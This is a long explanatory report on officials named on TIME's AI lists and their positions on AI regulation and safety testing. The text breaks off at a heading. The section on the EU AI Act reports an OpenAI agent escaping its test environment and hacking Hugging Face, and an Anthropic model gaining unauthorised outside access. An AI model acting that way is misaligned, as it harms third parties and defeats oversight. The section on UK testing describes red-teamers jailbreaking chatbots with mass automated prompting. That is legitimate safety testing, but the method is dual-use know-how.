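# Government officials on the TIME100 AI lists and their positions on AI risk and regulation

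## The lists and the officials named on them

The TIME100 AI is a yearly list of the hundred people whom TIME, the American news magazine, considers most influential in artificial intelligence. TIME published the first list in September 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the fourth on 27 August 2026. Most of the people on the lists run companies, do research or make art with the technology. A minority hold public office as ministers, legislators, regulators, managers of state funds, or staff of government bodies set up to test AI systems. These officials disagree about which dangers matter most, and about whether governments should respond with binding law, testing, control over computer chips, or mostly by not intervening.

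### How TIME chooses the hundred

TIME's editors and reporters choose who appears on the lists. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, Jacobs (2023) writes that the staff spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources, then narrowed down hundreds of nominations. They interviewed nearly everyone who made the first list. For the second list, the editors also consulted people from the first (TIME, 2024). For the third, they again asked industry leaders and dozens of experts for names (TIME, 2025). None of these accounts mentions a scoring rule, a vote or an outside jury.

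TIME sorts the hundred into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. Roughly, Leaders run large organisations, Innovators build products or make art, Shapers work on policy, advocacy or funding, and Thinkers are researchers and writers. The borders are loose, so the category is a poor guide to what an official does. In 2023 every official was a Shaper, as the full list in the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune shows. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024) put China's chief internet regulator, Zhuang Rongwen, among the Leaders and Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, among the Innovators. In 2026 TIME placed Arvind Raman, the acting head of the US government's AI testing centre, among the Leaders with Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

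Turnover on the lists is high. Ninety-one of the 2024 names were new, and only 16 of the 2025 names had appeared before, according to TIME (2025). The 2024 figure is partly a sign of how fast the field changes, as TIME wrote in its letter to readers that year. But TIME also wrote that its editors were looking for the best new additions, which would produce high turnover even if the field stood still. An official who drops off the list after a year has not necessarily lost power.

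### Who counts as an official

In this report, an official is someone who held a public office, a legislative seat or a post in a state body when TIME named them. This includes some people who would not call themselves politicians. Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving were technical staff at Britain's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests AI models. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Amandeep Singh Gill and Doreen Bogdan-Martin work for the United Nations system and answer to no single government. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan was both national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and chair of G42, an AI company, so his public and commercial roles are hard to separate.

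Professors at public universities and state academies do not count as officials here, nor do executives of state-owned companies, such as Tareq Amin of the Saudi firm Humain. Pope Leo XIV, whom TIME named in 2025, is also excluded because he speaks about AI as the head of a church, though he is technically a head of state. Alondra Nelson is the only person included after leaving government, which she did some months before the 2023 list appeared. She had recently headed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and her influence came largely from her work there.

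| Official | Office when named | Listed | Left that office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair, Frontier AI Taskforce, UK | 2023 | |
| Audrey Tang | Minister of Digital Affairs, Taiwan | 2023 | May 2024 |
| Omar Al Olama | Minister of Artificial Intelligence, UAE | 2023 | |
| Margrethe Vestager | Executive Vice-President, European Commission | 2023 | Late 2024 |
| Anna Eshoo | US Representative, California | 2023 | January 2025 |
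| Ted Lieu | US Representative, California | 2023 | |
| Elham Tabassi | Associate director for emerging technologies, National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), US | 2023 | |
| Alondra Nelson | Researcher and policy adviser; former White House science official | 2023 | Before listing |
| Gina Raimondo | US Secretary of Commerce | 2024 | January 2025 |
| Arati Prabhakar | Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | 2024 | January 2025 |
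| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute | 2024 | February 2025 |
| Lina Khan | Chair, US Federal Trade Commission | 2024 | January 2025 |
| Martin Heinrich | US senator, New Mexico | 2024 | |
| Scott Wiener | California state senator | 2024 | |
| Thierry Breton | European Commissioner for Internal Market | 2024 | September 2024 |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK AISI | 2024 | |
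| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, UK AISI | 2024 | |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair, external advisory board, UK AISI | 2024 | |
| Sarah Cardell | Chief executive, Competition and Markets Authority, UK | 2024 | |
| Zhuang Rongwen | Director, Cyberspace Administration of China | 2024 | |
| Ashwini Vaishnaw | Minister of Electronics and Information Technology, India | 2024 | |
| Amandeep Singh Gill | UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology | 2024 | |
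| Faisal Al Bannai | Secretary general, Advanced Technology Research Council, UAE | 2024 | |
| Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan | National security adviser, UAE; chair, G42 | 2024 | |
| Yasir Al-Rumayyan | Governor, Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia | 2024 | |
| Endang Aminudin Aziz | Head of the national language agency, Indonesia | 2024 | |
| Henna Virkkunen | Executive Vice-President, European Commission | 2025 | |
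| Clara Chappaz | Minister for AI, France | 2025 | October 2025 |
| Oliver Ilott | Head, UK AISI | 2025 | |
| David Sacks | White House AI czar (2025) | 2025, 2026 | |
| Chris Murphy | US senator, Connecticut | 2025 | |
| Arvind Raman | Acting head, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); director, NIST | 2026 | |
| Doreen Bogdan-Martin | Secretary-General, International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency) | 2026 | |
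| Bernie Sanders | US senator, Vermont | 2026 | |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary for research and engineering, US Department of Defense | 2026 | |

The roster is complete for 2023 and 2024, but it probably omits some officials TIME named as Shapers in 2025 and 2026. A blank in the last column does not necessarily mean the person still holds the post as of December 2026.

The number of serving officials rose from seven on the first list to eighteen on the second, but none of the original seven reappeared. Sacks is the only person in the table with two listings. Offices recur much more often than people. The European Commission had a member on each of the first three lists (Vestager, then Breton, then Virkkunen), and so did Britain's testing body, counting the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government turned into the UK AISI in late 2023. The American equivalent appears under two names,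 as the US AI Safety Institute, which Kelly directed in 2024, and as its successor, CAISI, which Raman was running in 2026. Euronews (2025) reported that TIME credited Virkkunen with getting AI companies to sign a code of practice and Chappaz with unveiling a French evaluation institute, so the editors seem to have rewarded what an office had recently produced.

The selection of officials is also geographically lopsided. Ten of the eighteen officials on the 2024 list worked for American or British public bodies, going by the offices TIME gave for them, and three more came from the Gulf. Zhuang is the only Chinese official in the table. By contrast, *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, highlights six executives from Chinese firms on the 2026 list, including the heads of Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. The most likely explanation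 for the shortage of Chinese officials is that an American magazine relying on interviews and recommendations has easier access to a senator than to a Chinese regulator.

### Four ideas behind the officials' arguments

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so a system that was at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary now. Officials who want rules for frontier models usually intend them to apply only to a few large developers.

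**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some laws set thresholds based on it, such as the 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act, because developers can estimate it before training ends and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But compute is only a proxy for ability. As methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so models as capable as those a fixed threshold once covered start to fall below it.

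An **evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers may ask a model to break into a practice computer network, or stage a situation to see whether it deceives its user. Success proves that the model has an ability, but failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to draw it out.

The last idea is the difference between **present and catastrophic harms**. Present harms include biased decisions about loans or hiring, fraud with cloned voices, and job loss. Catastrophic harms would be far larger and mostly have not happened yet. For example, an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon, or people could lose the ability to correct or shut down a system that acts against their interests.

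That last distinction shapes much of the policy argument. Courts and consumer agencies can act on a fraud after it happens. Officials who worry about a catastrophe can't wait for one and then measure it, so they tend to ask for tests and safety plans in advance, on evidence that sceptics find thin. This worry was prominent when TIME put together its first list. A few months earlier, as Jacobs recounts, hundreds of scientists and company heads had signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Plenty of officials take both kinds of harm seriously, and some harms are hard to place in either group. Job losses are one example, because labour ministries are used to dealing with the loss of a few thousand jobs but not with the loss of most jobs.

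### What a listing is evidence of

The editors choose people they judge to be influential, which does not mean they endorse those people's views. They could not consistently endorse everyone on the 2026 list, since it includes both Sacks, who has argued for light regulation, and Sanders, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Jacobs called the first hundred people "in many ways a map of the relationships and power centers" behind AI, and listed "rivals and regulators" among them.

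How well the list maps influence depends on what the word means. The State of AI (2026), a commentary site, argues that it covers too much. Liang Mong Song made the 2026 list because, as co-head of the chipmaker SMIC, he helps decide how many advanced chips China can produce, while Paris Hilton made it because she has a large audience. Similarly, the list gives one line each to a commissioner who enforces a statute, a senator who campaigns for one that may never pass, and the head of a language agency in Jakarta, although these officials have very different kinds of power.

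The site also objects to the method, arguing that if editors begin by asking established people for names, the list partly reflects whom the field would like to see recognised. That seems correct, and the method probably favours officials whom companies already deal with over the civil servants who draft rules. Being left off the list is also weak evidence that someone lacks influence. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026) objected that the latest list left out the chief executives of Nvidia and AMD, the two best-known American designers of AI chips. Huang had been on all three earlier lists, and Nvidia was still important when the 2026 list left him out.

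TIME and its owners have business ties to companies whose people appear on the lists. Jacobs disclosed in 2023 that TIME's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI start-ups, as had Salesforce, the software company that Marc Benioff runs. A Salesforce executive appeared on each of the first three lists. TIME also has partnerships with OpenAI and Scale AI, both of which had people on the lists. PepsiCo, Cognizant, General Catalyst and Qualcomm sponsored the dinner that accompanied the 2025 list, and the chief executives of Cognizant and Qualcomm were among that year's TIME Leaders. Cognizant sponsored again in 2026, along with Deloitte and Booking.com. The State of AI reports no sign that sponsors affect who gets named. It makes the narrower argument that TIME has built a business on bringing the industry together, with guests drawn from the list. Some of those guests are officials,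 including Bogdan-Martin, who was announced as a speaker at the 2026 dinner on a programme that also included the heads of the sponsoring companies.

The 2024 list came with a different disclosure. Two of its reporters, Harry Booth and Tharin Pillay, had joined TIME through the Tarbell fellowship, a programme for early-career journalists funded mostly by Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is a major funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, and its president, Cari Tuna, was on the same list. TIME said it is editorially independent of both the foundation and the fellowship. Booth wrote that year's profiles of Zhuang and Al Bannai, while Tuna's carried the byline "TIME Staff". These ties give readers some reason to check a profile's account of an official's views on catastrophic risk against the official's own speeches, bills and votes, though none of this shows that the funding affected who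 was listed or what the profiles said.

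## Officials behind binding rules in Europe, California and China

Seven of the officials TIME named wrote, sponsored or enforced binding rules that apply to AI. Margrethe Vestager, Thierry Breton and Henna Virkkunen all worked on the European Union's AI Act. Scott Wiener wrote two bills in California, one of which became law. Zhuang Rongwen's agency regulates public chatbots in China. Lina Khan and Sarah Cardell applied general competition and consumer law to AI companies.

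### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mostly regulates uses of AI, with stricter duties for riskier uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The next level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams, decides who gets a loan or helps to steer a surgical robot. Companies may sell these systems, but they must manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The third level requires only openness, so a chatbot's maker, for instance, must ensure that users know they are talking to a machine. The Act adds no significant duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

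This scheme doesn't suit a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which has no single use, so lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models while negotiating the Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a Commission release reprinted by PubAffairs Bruxelles. The developer must document the model, inform companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

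Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning risk from powerful models that could spread widely and harm public health, security or society as a whole. Under the European Union's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and it can change the threshold as technology changes. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Otherwise, Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents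 to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit. The developer must also protect the model against theft and tampering.

The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns the Act's broad duties to "assess and reduce" risks into procedures. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, developers are to write down in advance which levels of risk they will accept, and to send the AI Office a report on each model. They must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in another way, and the Commission has told such companies to expect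 more scrutiny, Euronews reported.

The AI Office could not punish anyone under this chapter until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. The office can also have a model taken off the market.

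Enforcement of the high-risk rules depends more on national authorities, which are behind schedule. Member states were supposed to name a single contact point by August 2025, but only eight had notified the Commission of one by March 2026, according to Gao's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In November 2025, fifteen months after the Act entered into force, the Commission proposed to amend it. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

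| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans | In force since February 2025 |
| New ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | In force since August 2026 |
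| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | In force since August 2026, or since 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

The postponement also lets more systems avoid the rules, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Existing systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. A company that starts selling a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to private employers indefinitely.

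The omnibus also simplified paperwork for smaller and mid-sized companies and lowered the maximum fines for mid-sized ones. But it also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems in which one company built both the model and the product, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the office may enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It may charge a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day. The omnibus did not change the duties in Article 55 for the most powerful models.

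### Vestager, Breton and Virkkunen

Vestager, a Danish politician who ran EU competition policy for a decade, thought the public debate had its priorities wrong. In June 2023, weeks after the statement on extinction appeared, she told the BBC that a risk of extinction might exist but "the likelihood is quite small". She was more worried that AI would discriminate against people because of bias in its training data.

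She did not dismiss the larger danger, though. In an interview reported in Axios' *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer* (2024), she spoke of "individual existential risks" from systems that judge people's job and college applications, loans, mortgages and medical treatment. She argued that dealing with those first would better prepare governments to deal with threats to humanity. She also compared the moment to 1955, two years before governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, and called for worldwide governance of AI safety, even with governments the EU fundamentally disagrees with. In late 2024, near the end of her term, she told MLex, a regulatory news service, that if people are lazy, "We will not be the decision makers any more."

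Breton, the French commissioner for the internal market, focused more on the developers of the largest models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed letting these developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Breton wanted binding duties, and he accused Mistral, the French AI company lobbying against them, of defending its business rather than the public interest. That December, negotiators agreed on the two levels of rules he supported, with transparency for all general-purpose models and stricter duties for the most powerful. Breton also promoted the Act as industrial policy, calling it "a launchpad for EU startups". He resigned in September 2024, less than two weeks after TIME listed him, so he played no part in enforcing these duties.

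Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative, took over the technology portfolio in December 2024, when European leaders were more worried about competitiveness. Shortly before the omnibus proposal, Euronews' *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* (2025) quoted her saying the Commission remained "very committed to the main principles" of the law. When Parliament and the member states agreed on the amendments, she said in the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) that they would help companies innovate "without lowering the bar on safety". She describes the code of practice as part of the same effort because it gives companies a known way to comply.

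Since August 2026 Virkkunen has sounded more like an enforcer. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). She told Euractiv that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). That summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

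Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because it generally exempts research and testing that a company does before it releases a model. If they are right, the duty to control dangerous models starts only at release, even though the models can do damage before then. The AI Office is also small, with about 40 people in its safety unit, according to a New York Times article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

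*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic questions, including how many incidents had happened and whether newer models are harder to monitor. By then Virkkunen was seeking international rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, much as Vestager had wanted.

The Commission's stated principles hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, but its priorities did. All three commissioners defended binding law and said that it would help European business. Vestager worried most about decisions on jobs, education and loans, which are largely the high-risk uses whose rules the omnibus postponed. The duties that Breton defended for the largest models stayed in place, and the AI Office began to enforce them. Someone who shares Vestager's view of which harms are most pressing could reasonably call this a change of policy.

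### Wiener's two bills in California

Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, began with catastrophic risks. His first bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and build in a way to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable, and required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

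Liability was the most disputed part of SB 1047. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and it let California's attorney general sue those who broke the rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for later violations. Critics, including some AI researchers and venture capitalists, said this would deter companies from publishing open-weight models, because a developer can't control what others do with them. Wiener had already softened the bill in response to such complaints, for example by dropping a proposed new state agency and criminal penalties for false statements.

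TIME named Wiener in September 2024, while the bill awaited a decision from Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, writing that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a risky setting or handled sensitive data. Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

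Newsom was right that a model's size is an imperfect guide to its danger. But the possibility that small models are also dangerous is a reason to extend a law to them rather than leave large ones unregulated. Exactly a year after his veto, he signed Wiener's next bill, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

That bill, SB 53, requires much less and relies on disclosure. It followed a report from experts Newsom convened after the veto. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Anyone who releases a new frontier model must publish a report on it. Developers must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report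 dangers. It contains no audit or shutdown requirement and no general duty to withhold a dangerous model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but its future depends partly on whether the federal government overrides state AI laws.

### One model under each law

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that it processes. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Two are for producing a prediction and four are for working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. This gives

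6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The example is realistic. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is almost exactly this size.

| Law | Test | Result | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 operations | Covered, at 360 times the line | Documentation, information for companies building on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data |
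| AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | Presumed covered, at 3.6 times the line | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Not covered, at 36% of the compute line | None |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Not covered, at 36% of the line | None for this model |

The developer would also have to notify the Commission that its model had passed 10^25 operations. Publishing the weights would not exempt the developer, because the Act's exemptions for open models do not cover those with systemic risk. In California, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens before SB 53 applied. It could also reach SB 53's threshold without a larger first run, because the law counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

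### Zhuang and China's rules for public chatbots

China's main rules on generative AI contain no compute threshold. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which Zhuang directed when TIME listed him, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, act against discrimination, and keep out content that the state forbids, such as calls to subvert state power. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Our hypothetical model would therefore need state clearance before public release, and so would a much smaller chatbot. The agency compromised with industry on accuracy. Its April 2023 draft would have required generated content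 to be true and accurate, but the final text asks providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Political control is central, but Chinese regulators also consider catastrophic risk. In September 2024, a standards committee under the agency's guidance published a governance framework that lists the possibility that humans lose control of advanced AI.

### Khan and Cardell, using existing law

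Khan argued that AI companies were not exempt from existing laws. Under her, the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In September 2024 the agency announced five cases over deceptive AI products and claims, including one against a company that advertised a "robot lawyer". It also studied the investments of Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic, because Khan feared that a few large firms would control the inputs that newcomers need.

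Cardell raised the same concern in Britain. In April 2024 she said that her Competition and Markets Authority had found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving six large technology firms. The authority then examined several of these deals, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, and blocked none. Regulators can begin this approach without a new statute, but it depends heavily on who is in charge. In December 2025, after Khan had left, her former agency set aside one of the five orders, which concerned a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. These laws also do not give either agency a general power to require tests for dangerous capabilities before a model is released.

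### The cost to smaller firms

Opponents of the European and Californian rules say that large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff while start-ups cannot, and that this slows the whole field. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus only gave Brussels more time. In July 2025, executives of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

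Vestager told Axios that the EU regulates technology "because we want people and business to embrace it". She blamed the weakness of European start-ups on fragmented capital markets and poor access to chips and computing power. She may well be right, but that doesn't show that compliance is cheap. Virkkunen also argues that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, but she partly conceded that compliance is a burden when she backed simpler paperwork for smaller firms. Wiener's approach was to exempt smaller firms, through a $100 million training-cost threshold in SB 1047 and a revenue threshold for the heaviest duties in SB 53.

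The strength of the objection depends on which rules it targets. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of its peak speed, 10^25 operations cost roughly $14 million, and the model in the example roughly $50 million. A well-funded start-up can reach Europe's line for systemic risk, as Mistral has, but few small firms will. The high-risk rules do burden small firms, because a company with ten employees can build a CV-sorting tool, but such a tool could also harm applicants. Consumer groups doubt that small firms benefited most from the delay. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Agustín Reyna of the European consumer organisation BEUC called the omnibus proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech".

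## Officials behind government testing and voluntary standards

A law on dangerous models is hard to enforce unless someone outside the AI developers can tell which models are dangerous. In early 2023, almost everyone with the skills and access to do that worked for a developer. Britain and the United States responded by hiring technical staff and asking companies to let them test new models, but gave the staff no power to give the companies orders. Nine of the officials on TIME's lists created, ran or advised the bodies that do this work.

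### How a government institute tests a model

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each to promise early access to new models, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). They had not agreed on what "access" meant. British officials asked for the weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. The officials accepted a connection to models running on the companies' own computers, which was enough for the tests they planned.

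Under that arrangement, a company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers kept classified information out of their questions. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers work around this restriction by asking about a harmless virus, because a model that can give detailed experimental advice about it could do the same for a dangerous one.

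Testers check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, act on its own over many steps, or manipulate people. They also attack its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes four testers asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used a program to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave a detailed answer. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

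The testers send their findings to the developer, which tries to fix any problems and reports back. The institute often doesn't publish its results or say whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. It can't block a release and doesn't certify models as safe. Irving said that the science of evaluations was "not strong enough" to rule out every risk, and that some of the necessary experiments could only happen inside the companies.

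### Britain's institute and the people who built it

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce two months after publishing an essay in the Financial Times called *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He used "God-like AI" to mean a system that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He thought such a system might escape human control and make humanity obsolete or destroy it, and that a few companies were racing to build it with little oversight. One remedy he described was to confine this research to a highly secure facility, "the Island", and to allow commercial use only of systems that researchers had proved safe.

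The body Hogarth chairs has nothing like that power. An early investor in Anthropic, he sold his stake after joining, when the company was worth about $4 billion. By May 2026, Anthropic was heading for a valuation of $900 billion, according to The Star. His later public language is milder than the essay's. In 2025 he called AI safety work "a global public good" that no company or country could manage alone.

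Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped organise the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, said in a television interview that June that AI might enable attacks that kill many people within two years. He then objected that the headlines had made this sound like a firm prediction. His best-known work for the government, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, was mostly about data centres and getting people to use AI, though it also recommended expanding the institute. He left his post as the prime minister's AI adviser in July 2025. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that Jade Leung took over. She splits her time between Downing Street and the institute.

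Leung, Irving and Oliver Ilott talk less about how likely a catastrophe is than about whether governments could detect one in advance. Leung left OpenAI's governance team for the institute in October 2023, taking a large pay cut. She told TIME that decisions about AI need "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people". In 2026 she said that the speed of the technology compared with governments keeps her up at night. Irving's main concern is what the tests can miss, and he has said he would ask for the weights again if his staff needed them. Ilott, a civil servant who directed the institute when it was new, wrote with Leung that evaluations give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when, and how to intervene". Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has since replaced Ilott as interim director.

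When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which narrowed its work to the kinds of risk Hogarth had written about. The AI Security Institute has grown since then, and lists funding of £66 million (about $88 million) a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its annual funding is nearly nine times what its American counterpart will receive in 2026.

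Some of this money pays for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The institute builds practice networks and lets models attack them. One simulates a corporate network, and the attack on it has 32 steps that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back because of its hacking ability. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, and that was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks.

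In July 2026 the AI Security Institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. It matched the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models that had performed about as well on cyber tasks, and counted the months between their release dates. The gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so if a pre-release test finds a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model, defenders may have only about half a year before something similar is freely available. The estimate is rough, and the institute has also found that giving models more computing power during a test changes how capable they look and how fast the most advanced models seem to improve.

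### From Tabassi's framework to Kelly's institute

The American effort began with a management guide. Elham Tabassi led the work on the AI Risk Management Framework at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, which published it in January 2023, according to NIST (2023). Companies may use it or ignore it. It has four functions, and a hospital that wants to buy software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might apply them like this:

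| Function | What the organisation does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | Names a doctor who can switch the software off |
| Map | Works out who will use the system and what could go wrong | Notes that nurses may start ignoring alarms if too many are false |
| Measure | Tests for those problems and tracks them | Compares missed cases across age and ethnic groups |
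| Manage | Decides what to fix, accept or abandon | Changes the alarm threshold, retrains staff or rejects the product |

The framework treats AI risk as dependent on people and institutions as well as software, so a model that works well in one hospital may be unsafe in another. But it lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. A careless company can complete all four steps and still accept a risk that most of its customers would not.

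Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST. She chose Kelly, a lawyer who had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, to direct it, with Tabassi as chief technology officer. In San Francisco in November 2024, Raimondo told officials from other countries' institutes that she supported developing AI but thought it unwise to do so as fast as possible without considering the consequences.

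Kelly took what she called "a really broad view of AI safety". In TIME's interview *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), she included faked content and harms to privacy along with threats to national security and public safety. She argued that safety doesn't slow innovation, because people adopt technology they trust. She also said senators from both parties had told her that her $10 million budget should have been $100 million.

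On 29 August 2024 her institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the companies, but neither agreement gave it a veto. The two institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to TIME, they found that the Claude model was better than any other they had tested at software tasks that could speed up AI research, and that attackers could "routinely" get around its safeguards.

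### CAISI and the 2026 testing order

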